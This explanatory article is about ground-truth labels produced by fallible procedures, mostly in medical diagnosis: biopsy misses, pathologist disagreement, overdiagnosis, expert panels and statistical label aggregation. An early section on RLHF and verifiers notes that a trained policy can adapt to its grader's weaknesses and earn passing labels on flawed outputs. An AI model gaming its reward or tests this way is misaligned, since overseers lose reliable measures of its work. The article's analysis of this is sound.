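# When ground-truth labels are themselves outputs of a fallible procedure

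## What is a ground-truth label and who produces it?

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of answers that developers treat as correct when they train a model and measure its accuracy. Each answer is a label attached to one case, such as "malignant" for a tissue image or "spam" for an email. Many labels are judgements by a doctor, an expert panel, a court, a crowd of paid workers or an earlier model, and any procedure for reaching such judgements can err. Any field that learns from expert judgement faces the questions of how often the procedure errs, what a model learns from the errors, and whether a model can become more accurate than its labels. These questions matter more in AI now that developers also use fallible judgements as rewards and train systems to get as many favourable ones as they can.

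### From a tissue sample to a number

When a man has a suspected prostate tumour, a urologist removes thin cores of tissue with a needle. A laboratory slices and stains them, and a pathologist reads the slides and writes a report. Later, a researcher or a script turns the report into a number, 1 for cancer or 0 for no cancer. The dataset stores this number with a scan of the slide.

The **target fact** is what the label should report, here whether the man has cancer. The **labelling procedure** is the chain of people, instruments and rules that produces the label, including the needle and the script. The **recorded label** is the 1 or 0 in the file. An error anywhere in the chain can make the recorded label differ from the target fact. Pathologists sometimes misread slides, and a script can extract the wrong result from a report. Whether a label is correct also depends on which fact it is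 meant to report. If the needle misses the tumour, the pathologist may read the slide correctly, and the recorded 0 will be right about the tissue on the slide but wrong about the patient.

A single dataset can contain labels from several sources. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo et al., 2022) describes PANDA, a competition in which 1,290 developers built algorithms to grade prostate biopsies. They trained on 10,616 scanned biopsies, each labelled "no tumour" or given a grade from 1 to 5 based on the tumour's growth patterns. The organisers took the labels for the 5,160 Dutch biopsies from pathologists' routine reports, while a single specialist graded the 5,456 Swedish ones. Panels produced most of the test labels. For the American biopsies, two specialists read each case, a third settled disagreements, and the panel could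 consult extra stains that help to identify tumour.

Two biopsies in PANDA can therefore have the same grade but quite different histories. This history is called **label provenance**, and it covers who or what produced the label, from what evidence and under what rules. The specialist who graded the Swedish training biopsies was also the only grader of one external test set, so an algorithm that had learned that person's habits could have scored higher on that test. The grades alone would not reveal this possibility. The organisers had European and American specialists grade cases from each other's continents and found close agreement, which makes a large effect unlikely.

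### What models do with labels

In supervised training, a developer feeds the model an input, such as a scan, and the model computes a probability for each possible label. A formula called the loss measures how far those probabilities are from the recorded label, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss, repeating this over many cases. The developer then tests the model on cases held back from training and counts how often its output matches the recorded labels. Both training and testing use only the recorded label, not the fact it is meant to record. If the test labels contain the pathologists' mistakes, a model that reproduces those mistakes will score better than one that avoids them.

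Language models also learn from labels in **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**, where people rate a model's outputs, often by picking the better of two answers. Developers train a second model, the **reward model**, to predict the ratings. This is ordinary supervised training, with the rater's choice as the recorded label. They then train the language model itself, called the **policy** in this setting, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The target fact may be which answer is better, but the label shows only which one a particular rater preferred.

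**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces the raters with a **verifier**, an automatic checker such as an answer key, a suite of software tests, or an **LLM judge** (a language model that grades outputs). The policy attempts a problem, the verifier passes or fails the attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. A pass is a recorded label too, since a program can pass every test and still contain a bug that the tests do not cover. In both methods, the policy generates the cases that receive labels, and training pushes it towards whatever earns a good label, whether or not the label is correct. The policy's outputs can therefore adapt to the labeller's weaknesses, unlike the tissue on a pathologist's slide.

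### Counting the errors

Suppose 100 men have biopsies, 40 of them have cancer, and someone knows for certain which 40. The recorded labels might then compare with the facts as follows.

| | Recorded label 1 (cancer) | Recorded label 0 (no cancer) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has cancer | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Has no cancer | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 37 | 63 | 100 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of truly positive cases that the procedure labels positive, here 34 of 40, or 0.85. **Specificity** is the share of truly negative cases that it labels negative, here 57 of 60, or 0.95. **Youden's J** is their sum minus 1, here 0.80, which is also the rate of positive labels among men with cancer (85%) minus the rate among men without it (5%). J is 1 for a perfect procedure and 0 for an uninformative one.

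The share of correct labels, 91 in 100, is easier to understand but can mislead. A clerk who wrote 0 for every man without checking anything would be right 60 times in this group, and 99 times in a group where only one man had cancer. The clerk's sensitivity is 0 and specificity is 1, so J is 0 in both groups.

These numbers don't show what kind of mistakes the procedure makes. Suppose every cancer had the same 15% chance of going unrecorded, whatever it looked like. The six misses would then be **random error**: given the target fact, they do not depend on the features of the case. Suppose instead that all six were very small tumours, which the pathologist tends to overlook. That is **systematic error**, and a model can learn to predict it, because "very small tumour, therefore 0" is a pattern in the data. The effect on a model trained on these labels can be very different in the two cases,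 even though the table is the same.

The table also depends on someone knowing the target fact. In practice, researchers compare a procedure with a **reference standard**, another procedure whose result they treat as correct. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a set of reporting rules for studies of medical tests, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present, and reserves "gold standard" for one that makes no errors. A published sensitivity therefore measures agreement with a standard that may itself be wrong, and it can change when researchers define that standard differently. It also varies with how patients present and which tests they have already had, so a biopsy has no single sensitivity that holds at every hospital.

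### Where the term comes from

The phrase "ground truth" came to machine learning from remote sensing, the study of the Earth's surface from aircraft and satellites, where it means measurements that people make on the ground to check or calibrate the data collected from above. Woodhouse (2021), in *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term*, traced this use to American military reconnaissance papers from early 1964, with civilian scientists following in 1965. Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, reported that the term had already fallen into disfavour, partly because collection errors had sometimes turned ground truth into "false data", and suggested "surface observations" instead.

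Woodhouse regards "ground truth" as a colloquial name for what measurement theory calls an accepted reference value, which is the value people agree to compare against and may not be the true one. He accepts the phrase for clear-cut categories, such as whether a field contains wheat, which a person standing in the field can tell. For continuous quantities, the measurement on the ground may be the worse one. In Greenland, researchers compared weather station and satellite measurements of albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. Each station's instrument covered at most 346 square metres, while one satellite pixel covered about 214,000. The stations measured their own patch of snow well but overestimated the albedo of the surrounding area by up to 10%. The height of a forest canopy has no single true value until someone chooses a definition, because foresters have at least seven,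 which can differ by several metres for the same stand of trees.

### Is every ground truth constructed?

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) extend this kind of doubt to all training data. They argue that people and technologies construct every ground truth through a series of choices: where, when and whom to observe, which features to record, who defines the possible labels and who assigns them. Different choices would have produced a different ground truth for the same task. This is also true of data recorded by instruments. One team trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and got 74% accuracy; after the team merged the types into five, a new model reached 92%. The right set of labels depends on which types of terrain the people choosing a landing site need to tell apart.

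Högberg and colleagues' example of expert labels is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* benchmark (1987), which describes 8,124 hypothetical specimens from 23 species in a field guide. The guide classed each species as definitely edible, definitely poisonous, or of unknown edibility and not recommended. The dataset's maker combined the last two groups into a single "poisonous" class, and the files no longer show which species were unknown. Högberg and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many papers would have reported different conclusions with all three classes.

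Labels depend on choices, but they can still be wrong, because once someone has chosen what a label means, the facts determine whether it is correct. Whoever compiled the mushroom dataset could have filed the unknown species differently, but that would not have changed whether any of them make people ill. If one of those species turns out to be harmless, the entry "poisonous" was false all along, provided the label was about toxicity. If the label meant only "the guide does not recommend eating this", the same entry is correct.

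Högberg and colleagues blur this distinction at one point. They prefer "constructing sense" of data to "making sense" of it, because "making sense" implies that a ground truth exists independently, before anyone identifies it. They are right if "ground truth" means the dataset, since no dataset exists before someone builds it. But if it means the target fact, one of their own examples counts against their view. They describe a catalogue of Martian craters that counted a crater as fresh only when there were images from both before and after the impact, and they remark that it probably labelled some "genuinely fresh" craters as not fresh. Such a crater can be genuinely fresh only if its age does not depend on what the catalogue contains.

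The same ambiguity runs through Högberg and colleagues' replies to critics. Some readers may hold that these datasets are simply the best representations of natural facts. Högberg and colleagues answer that different choices would have produced different datasets, which is true, but one of those datasets could still be closer to the facts than another. They also reject the idea that an expert is an oracle who is always right, or a sensor who registers neutrally, because medical experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings. Labels from crowds vary as well. This is good evidence, and in medicine it is evidence of error. At least one of two radiologists who disagree about whether a lump is malignant is mistaken, while people who disagree about whether a sentence sounds positive may not be. Högberg and colleagues also deny that more data, or more kinds of data, could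 remove the dependence on choices. They answer the complaint that documenting all this is too much work by saying that people cannot use the labels properly without the documentation. These last two answers don't need the stronger claim that there are no facts behind the labels.

### Labels without the reasoning behind them

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) draws on eleven months of observation in 2019 at a hospital where the source of labels became a practical problem. Managers in the radiology department, most of them practising radiologists, were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. One outlined brain tumours, one estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, two assessed breast lesions, and one sorted chest X-rays by urgency. The tools' published scores were high. The bone-age tool, for example, had an AUC of 0.989, where 1 means the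 tool ranks every positive case above every negative one and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The hospital then tested the tools against labels from its own specialists, and the results were disappointing for all five.

The managers looked for reasons by asking how people had arrived at the labels. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the finding as a gap between "know-what" and "know-how". A label records the expert's verdict but not how the expert reached it, by comparing earlier images, weighing the patient's history or drawing on long practice. In the study behind the mammogram tool, radiologists had read each image without the patient's earlier ones to keep the comparison with the model fair, although skipping those images counts as malpractice in ordinary practice.

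The managers soon doubted their own labels too. Their several standards for outlining a brain tumour gave different outlines, and one manager admitted having no idea how consistent the department's bone-age readings were. For the chest tool, they had reclassified an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal". This changed how many cases the tool was supposed to move up the queue, even though the patients' hearts were the same as before.

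The gap between verdict and reasoning plausibly explains the poor results, but the hospital's tests could not isolate its effect. Unfamiliar patients or images, or mistakes in the hospital's own labels, could also have caused them. The explanation fits the breast tools least well. Their developers had taken labels from biopsies, pathology or a year of follow-up, whereas the hospital scored the tools mostly against one radiologist's reading, so a tool could be marked wrong when it was right. One manager said that in the mammogram test the model had often been wrong, and so had the radiologist.

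The hospital went further with the bone-age, brain-tumour and chest tools, although the field had no agreed standard of correctness for bone age or brain tumours. One manager thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve on it, and the chest tool only reordered a queue of images that radiologists would still read. The breast tools stalled. Biopsies and long-term follow-up could have settled most of the disputed cases, but they were expensive and often unavailable.

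## How often is a biopsy diagnosis wrong?

A biopsy can mislead in three ways. The needle can miss the tumour, the pathologist can misread the slide, or the pathologist can correctly identify a cancer that would never have harmed the patient. Researchers have directly measured how often the first two happen, although always by comparison with another fallible procedure. Harmless cancers are harder to count because doctors often treat them and then never learn whether they would have caused harm.

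### When the needle misses

In a standard prostate biopsy, a urologist takes 10 to 12 cores under ultrasound guidance without knowing where a tumour might lie. Ahmed, El-Shater Bosaily and colleagues measured how much this procedure misses by also giving men a much denser biopsy (*Diagnostic accuracy of multi-parametric MRI and TRUS biopsy in prostate cancer (PROMIS)*, 2017). They enrolled 740 men with suspected cancer and no earlier biopsy at 11 British centres. The 576 who completed the trial had an MRI scan, then a "template mapping" biopsy with a core every 5 mm across the whole prostate, then a standard biopsy under the same anaesthetic. The people reporting each test did not know the results of the others.

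The template biopsy was the reference standard. The trial counted a cancer as clinically significant if it filled at least 6 mm of a single core or had a Gleason score of 4+3 or higher. (The score lists the tumour's most common growth pattern first, so 4+3 is worse than 3+4.)

| | Template: significant cancer | Template: none, or not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard biopsy: significant cancer | 111 | 13 | 124 |
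| Standard biopsy: none, or not significant | 119 | 333 | 452 |
| Total | 230 | 346 | 576 |

The standard biopsy's sensitivity was therefore 48% and its specificity 96%, which gives a Youden's J of just under 0.45. Of the 452 men whose standard biopsy showed no significant cancer, 26% did have significant cancer. Some of these men would still have been diagnosed with a cancer that seemed insignificant, because the needle can hit the edge of a tumour and make it look smaller or milder than it is.

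The standard biopsy missed lower-grade cancers more often. It missed 13 of the 56 significant cancers with a Gleason score of 4+3 or higher (23%), and 106 of the 174 that qualified only by their length in the core (61%). Missed cancers matter most for a model that uses MRI scans, because a scan may show a tumour when the patient is labelled as having none. This conflict doesn't arise for a model that uses biopsy slides, since the missed tumour isn't on the slides either.

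The template biopsy is also imperfect. Ahmed and colleagues put its sensitivity at about 95%. In 13 men, the standard biopsy found significant cancer where the template biopsy had not, and the trial's rules counted these findings as false positives. Treating all 13 as real cancers would raise the standard biopsy's sensitivity only to 51%, which hardly changes the result.

The order of the tests is a more serious concern. For safety, the standard biopsy came second, when the first biopsy might already have left the prostate swollen and distorted. Ahmed and colleagues accept that this may have made the standard biopsy look less accurate. Different pathologists also read the two sets of cores, so some of the 119 misses may be due to differences in reading. The results also depend on the definition of "significant" cancer. When the researchers lowered the threshold to a Gleason score of 3+4 or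 4 mm of cancer in a core, the number of men with significant cancer rose from 230 to 331 and the standard biopsy's sensitivity rose to 60%.

### Who gets a biopsy at all

Before PROMIS, most studies of prostate MRI used one of two weaker reference standards, either the standard biopsy or a pathologist's examination of the whole prostate after surgery. But men have their prostates removed only after a biopsy finds cancer and they choose surgery, so studies of removed prostates excluded men whose cancers the biopsy missed. Grey and Ahmed (2017), in *The PROMIS trial*, add that these studies treated the mix of benign and malignant tissue in the removed prostates as if it were the mix in the population, which distorts the accuracy figures.

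This is a form of **verification bias**, which occurs when the result of an earlier test affects who gets the reference test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 men have cancer, and a scan flags 80 of them along with 180 of the 900 healthy men. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. Doctors then biopsy every flagged man but only a tenth of the others, including 2 of the 20 men with missed cancers and 72 of the 720 healthy men. Even if the biopsies make no mistakes, a researcher who counts only biopsied men will find that the scan flagged 80 of 82 men with cancer and cleared 72 of 252 healthy men, for an apparent sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 29%.

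PROMIS avoided this by giving men both biopsies whatever the MRI scan showed. MRI had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 41% for significant cancer. Doctors had already advised all the men to have a biopsy, so these figures apply to men with suspected prostate cancer, not to men in general.

*Study of the Correlation Between Multi-parametric MRI (MP-MRI) Prostate Findings* (Sharma, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), which compared MRI with the standard biopsy in 66 men, still calls that biopsy the gold standard, although it is a weaker reference than the template biopsy. The PROMIS table shows that a weaker reference can make a good test look inaccurate. A scan that agreed with the template biopsy in all 576 men would give 230 positive results. Scored against the standard biopsy, 119 of those would count as false alarms, and the scan's specificity would be 74%.

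The same problem affects the labels that train MRI models. In *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning*, Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues (2022) trained four neural network designs on scans from the same 75 surgical patients, once with each of four sets of labels. The first set consisted of radiologists' outlines on the scans, later confirmed with tissue. For the second, a pathologist outlined the cancer on slices of the removed prostate, and software aligned the slices with the scan. The other two came from an earlier AI model that graded the same slices, lesion by lesion for one set and pixel by pixel for the other.

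All 40 surgical patients in the test group had cancer, but the radiologists' confirmed outlines covered only 31 of them. Those outlines were also about a third smaller than the pathologist's. Networks trained on the radiologists' outlines did worse than those trained on labels from tissue, whatever the network design. Networks trained on the AI model's labels did about as well as those trained on the pathologist's, or better, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.94 for aggressive cancers in the surgical group.

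The evidence that tissue is better than radiologists' outlines is convincing, because the outlines left out cancer that was visible under the microscope. The evidence about grading is weaker, because the pathologist had outlined the cancers without grading them. In all four sets of training labels, an AI model classified which lesions were aggressive. Among 89 lesions that also had a targeted biopsy, its classification matched the biopsy's in 69. The study's second test group, 275 men, had a separate verification bias. Doctors had biopsied the places that radiologists found suspicious, so if a network found a cancer that the radiologist had overlooked, it could be counted as a false positive.

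### When pathologists disagree

A biopsy diagnosis depends partly on who reads the slide. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) asked 115 pathologists in eight US states to diagnose 60 breast biopsies each, from a pool of 240, using one slide per case. Three specialists had already read every case separately and then met to agree on a reference diagnosis. The participants matched it in 75% of their 6,900 readings. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue without atypia, and 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. For atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous, it was 48%. When participants disagreed with the panel on atypia, they chose a milder diagnosis about twice as often as a more serious one.

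The study does not support an error rate of nearly 25% in everyday practice. Atypia made up 30% of the test cases but accounts for only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies, and participants could not ask for more slides, extra stains or a second opinion. Halasey's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* reports that pathologists across the United States were frustrated because the study seemed to put their error rate that high. The panel was also fallible, as its members had agreed unanimously on 75% of the cases before they met. Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the panel's categories predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do.

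The pathologists could often tell when their diagnosis was less likely to be right. They matched the panel in 81% of readings when they rated the case fairly easy and 62% when they rated it difficult. A dataset that stores only the diagnosis omits these ratings, so its users can't use them to spot the less reliable labels.

Skin lesions were even harder to diagnose. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) had 187 pathologists each read 48 biopsies, again from a pool of 240, and grouped their diagnoses into five classes by the treatment each would call for. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists reread all or most of the same slides without knowing they had seen them before.

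| Class and typical diagnosis | Matched the panel | Two pathologists agreed | Same pathologist repeated the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary or mildly atypical mole | 92% | 71% | 77% |
| II: moderately atypical mole | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| III: severely atypical mole, melanoma in situ | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 46% | 63% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 77% | 83% |

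The first column of percentages groups slides by the panel's class, and the other two group them by the class a pathologist gave at the first reading. Those two columns give a minimum error rate that does not rely on the panel. If each slide has one correct class, at least one of two differing readings is wrong, so the error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. Pathologists changed their own verdict 33% of the time, so at least 16% of all readings in that comparison were wrong. Two different pathologists disagreed 45% of the time, which raises the minimum to 22%. The true rate could be higher, since two readings can agree and both be wrong.

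These rates also come from an unusually difficult set of slides. Class I lesions made up 10% of the test but about 83% of such biopsies in practice. The pathologists matched the panel in 52% of test readings. After adjusting for the usual mix of cases, Elmore and colleagues estimated that a panel would confirm 83% of everyday diagnoses, judge 8% too severe and judge 9% too mild. They also estimated that the panel would downgrade 16% of invasive melanoma diagnoses to class I or II, but upgrade only 0.5% of class I and II diagnoses to invasive melanoma. In a dataset built from routine reports, a "melanoma" label would therefore be much less trustworthy than a "benign" one.

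Other studies also found that diagnoses are less reliable in the middle of the scale. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier work in which breast pathologists re-read their own cases and repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of cases with atypia. Katz, O’Brien and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions*, used the majority diagnosis of up to nine pathologists as the reference standard for 217 skin lesions. Individual readings matched it 80% of the time overall and 51% for moderately atypical moles and similar lesions. These figures somewhat overstate agreement because each pathologist's own vote counted towards the majority.

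How researchers treat borderline cases can also change a reported error rate. *An NLP-Driven Framework for Automated Radiology–Pathology Concordance Assessment in Breast Biopsy*, published in April 2026, compares pathology results with what radiologists saw in 766 biopsies. At first, 59 pairs (7.7%) did not match. The researchers then excluded 46 lesions of uncertain malignant potential, which they considered indeterminate, and the mismatch rate fell to 1.7%. Excluding these lesions is reasonable if the aim is to catch clear mistakes, but readers can learn little from the lower rate about the cases that pathologists find hardest.

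### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, point out that doctors want to know whether a tumour will cause symptoms or death if untreated. Even a perfect biopsy reading may not show this, because a pathologist classifies the tissue by its appearance at one moment. Some growths meet the microscopic definition of cancer but would never have caused symptoms or death, and doctors call detecting them overdiagnosis.

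Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal overdiagnosis. *Lost in digitization*, a review of digital pathology, distinguishes it from a false positive, which further investigation can expose as a mistake. An overdiagnosed lesion meets the criteria for the disease, so it counts as a true positive, and a test that finds more such lesions can look more sensitive. None of the 12 studies in the review reported how much overdiagnosis there was.

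In a Miami Herald opinion piece, *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, Adamson and Welch argue that machine learning could make the problem worse. Their example is a mammogram model trained on pathologists' "cancer" labels. Such a model will find subtler abnormalities, which will lead to more biopsies and leave pathologists to judge ever smaller irregularities. Some of these will meet the definition of cancer without being dangerous, and a model that learns its labels better will find more of them. Cheaper and faster reading would add to the effect by encouraging doctors to test more tissue and more patients.

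There is good evidence that a cancer's appearance is an imperfect guide to the harm it will do. In PROMIS, 408 men had some cancer on the template biopsy but only 230 had significant cancer, and even "significant" was a judgement based on size and appearance. Ahmed and colleagues also cite the ProtecT trial, which randomly assigned men with prostate cancer to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. After a median of ten years, deaths from the disease did not differ between the groups, although treatment gave some protection against its spread.

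What counts as cancer can also change over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-read skin lesions from 20 years earlier without seeing the original diagnoses. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions originally called moles. A model trained on the later labels would diagnose more melanoma from the same tissue than one trained on the earlier labels.

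The best reply is that consistent reading is valuable even when the category is imperfect. Healthcare IT News quotes Adamson and Welch themselves as expecting machine diagnoses to be "more consistent and more replicable" than human ones. With moderately atypical moles, a second pathologist agrees with the first only a quarter of the time, so a patient's treatment can depend on who reads the slide. A consistent reader would remove that variation. It would also help researchers learn which lesions are dangerous, because they could follow patients whose slides had all met the same standard and then move the threshold.

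This is a strong answer to the problem of misread slides, but it doesn't remove overdiagnosis. A model that always calls a certain harmless lesion cancer will make the same mistake with every patient who has one, and there will be no disagreement between readers to reveal it. Adamson and Welch would keep disagreement visible by adding a third label, between "cancer" and "not cancer", for lesions on which a panel of pathologists disagrees. Labels based on long-term outcomes would be closer to what patients want to know, but outcomes take years to collect, and treatment hides what a tumour would have done. Until such evidence changes the threshold for diagnosing cancer, the effect of a consistent model depends largely on how hospitals use it. Overdiagnosis need not rise if the model reads only the biopsies that doctors would have taken anyway, but the risk grows if cheap and sensitive tools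 lead doctors to biopsy many more people.

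## What does a panel of experts add to a single opinion?

Single readers make mistakes, as pathologists do with skin and breast biopsies, so many teams that build datasets ask several experts to label each case and then combine the answers. A panel can remove some of the errors that one person would make, but how many depends on how the answers are combined and whether the experts tend to make the same mistakes.

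### Voting, arbitration and discussion

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes three common procedures. In a majority vote, three or more experts label each case separately, and the answer most of them give becomes the label. In senior arbitration, two or more experts label separately, and another expert, usually more senior, decides the cases on which they disagree. In discussion to consensus, the experts first label separately, then talk through their disagreements until everyone accepts one answer. Arbitration and discussion are both forms of **adjudication**, in which experts who disagree review a case together or refer it to another expert.

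Voting takes the least work, since nobody has to look at a case twice, but it can fail to produce an answer when there are more than two possible labels. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists graded about 1,500 photographs of the retina on a five-point scale. All three agreed on 56% of the images, and two of the three agreed on another 39%. On the remaining 5%, each specialist gave a different grade.

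Arbitration gives every case a label, even when the experts disagree. For an Egyptian survey, *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, three ophthalmologists graded each photograph, and a consultant with at least 14 years' experience decided whenever they were not unanimous. The consultant could therefore overrule two graders who agreed.

With only two possible labels, arbitration can be equivalent to a vote. In *A comprehensive multi-domain dataset for mitotic figure detection* (Aubreville, Wilm and colleagues, 2023), two pathologists judged whether each of thousands of tumour cells was dividing, and a third settled the roughly 20% on which they disagreed. The third opinion always created a two-to-one majority, so the labels were the same as if all three had voted on every cell, but took much less work to produce.

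The arbiter never sees a case on which the first two readers made the same mistake. This matters more when one of the readers is the system under test. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with a national screening programme's human graders. If the algorithm and the human grader agreed and no specialist had adjudicated the image, their shared grade became the reference, so a mistake they had both made was counted as correct for both.

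### When is a majority more accurate than its members?

Suppose three experts label cases as positive or negative. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one expert's mistake on a case doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong about it. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such experts, it would be right 94.2% of the time.

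Now suppose the three experts learned from the same teacher and all overlook the same kind of tumour, so they are always right or wrong together. Each is still right 80% of the time, and the majority is no more accurate, so the second and third opinions add nothing.

Real panels probably fall in between. If 10% of cases fool everybody, and each expert independently gets eight-ninths of the rest right, individual accuracy is again 80%. A majority vote of three experts is right 86.9% of the time, and no panel of such experts, however large, can exceed 90%.

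Voting can even make the labels worse. Suppose three experts all get the same 70% of cases right, and each independently has a one-in-three chance of being right on the other 30%. Each expert is then right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 77.8% of the time, because the right answer to a hard case usually loses the vote even when at least one expert gives it.

### What discussion found in photographs of the retina

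Krause and colleagues measured how much discussion adds to a vote. They studied diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors grade it from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs of good enough quality, then met to discuss every image on which they had disagreed until they reached a consensus. The researchers then scored the specialists' original grades against that consensus. For detecting moderate or worse disease, the results were:

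| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 74.6% | 99.1% |
| Specialist B | 74.4% | 99.3% |
| Specialist C | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Majority of the three | 88.1% | 99.4% |

210 images showed moderate or worse disease according to the consensus. The majority had missed 25 of them, grading 22 of those as having no retinopathy.

The researchers also had three general ophthalmologists grade the same images, and a retina specialist examined the 193 cases in which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. In 69, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 39 involved artefacts, such as marks from dust on the camera lens that look like disease. The same mark can appear in many photographs and cause the same mistake repeatedly. One specialist who recognises the dust can point it out to the others in a discussion, but would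 be outnumbered in a vote.

The three specialists' majority vote caught 88.1% of the diseased images, close to the roughly 87% expected if their misses had been independent. This comparison could not reveal mistakes that all three shared, however, because they discussed only the images on which they had disagreed. If all three missed the disease in a photograph, "no retinopathy" became the consensus and the miss counted as a correct answer.

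### How good is the consensus itself?

A panel's consensus also needs checking, and one way is to see whether a different panel would reach the same verdict. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which five panels of three retina specialists adjudicated the same 499 images. One panel met in person. The other four worked remotely, with members reviewing each disputed image in turn until they agreed. The study compared each remote panel's grades with the in-person panel's using kappa, which is 1 when two sets of grades match perfectly and 0 when they match no more often than by chance. The four values ranged from 0.921 to 0.963.

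This is strong evidence that the result does not depend much on who sits on the panel, but weaker evidence that the result is true, because all five panels looked at the same photographs and could have been misled in the same way. Krause and colleagues give the example of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Diagnosing it properly generally requires stereoscopic images or a scan that shows depth, so their panel used fatty deposits visible in flat photographs as a substitute. A patient can have one without the other, and the panel could not detect this by discussing the photograph.

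*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) applies the same caution to test scores. A model that scores 94% against labels that experts disagree on has matched those labels 94% of the time, which is different from being right about 94% of patients.

### A few careful labels among many ordinary ones

Discussing every photograph in a large training set would take too much time. Krause and colleagues therefore trained their model on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades from screening staff and ophthalmologists, and had specialists adjudicate only 3,737 others. They used the adjudicated grades to choose between model settings rather than to adjust the model's weights. They tried different options for settings such as the network design, the level of detail in the input images and the step size for weight adjustments, and kept those whose results best matched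 the adjudicated grades.

On the separate test images, the new model's AUC for moderate or worse disease was 0.986 against the consensus, compared with 0.942 for the team's earlier model. Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with much of this improvement. Their experiment can't establish that, because the new model also had more training data, sharper images and a newer network design, and the team did not tune an otherwise identical model on majority labels.

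A narrower result is better evidence for careful labels. When the researchers gave the model more detailed images, its AUC for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, but by only about 1% against the specialists' majority vote. In the less detailed images, a microaneurysm could be a single pixel or smaller. The majority vote had graded 58 of the 125 mild cases as healthy, so a model that detected disease in those cases would have been marked wrong. A team with only majority labels might have concluded that image detail hardly mattered.

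### Working out which experts to trust

A simple vote gives every expert the same weight. It would be better to give more weight to the accurate ones, but finding out who they are seems to require the correct answers. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate both at once. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, set out a close relative of it for labels with two values:

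1. Guess the labels. For each case, use the share of experts who voted positive as the probability that the case is positive.
2. Estimate the error rates. Treat those guesses as if they were correct, and calculate each expert's sensitivity and specificity, along with the overall share of positive cases.
3. Reweight the votes. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability for each case, so that accurate experts count for more.
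4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' theorem. Let *p* be the share of positive cases, *a* the probability of this exact set of votes if the case is positive, and *b* the probability of the same votes if the case is negative. Given the votes, the probability that the case is positive is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Raykar and colleagues simulated five radiologists in one experiment. Two were skilled, with sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.80 and specificities of 0.95 and 0.85, and three were novices, with sensitivities of 0.57, 0.60 and 0.55 and specificities of 0.62, 0.65 and 0.58. If both skilled readers call a lesion malignant and all three novices call it benign, a majority vote labels it benign. But if the readers err independently, the probability of these five opinions is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.43 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 0.056, for a malignant lesion and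 0.05 × 0.15 × 0.62 × 0.65 × 0.58, or about 0.0018, for a benign one. About 23.5% of the lesions in the dataset were malignant, so the probability that this one is malignant is about 91%.

Raykar and colleagues extended the method to train a classifier at the same time. They replaced the single value of *p* with the classifier's prediction for each case, based on features such as the lesion's shape, and retrained the classifier on the updated probabilities after each round. With the simulated radiologists, this classifier had an AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.882 for one trained on majority votes and 0.915 for one trained on biopsy results.

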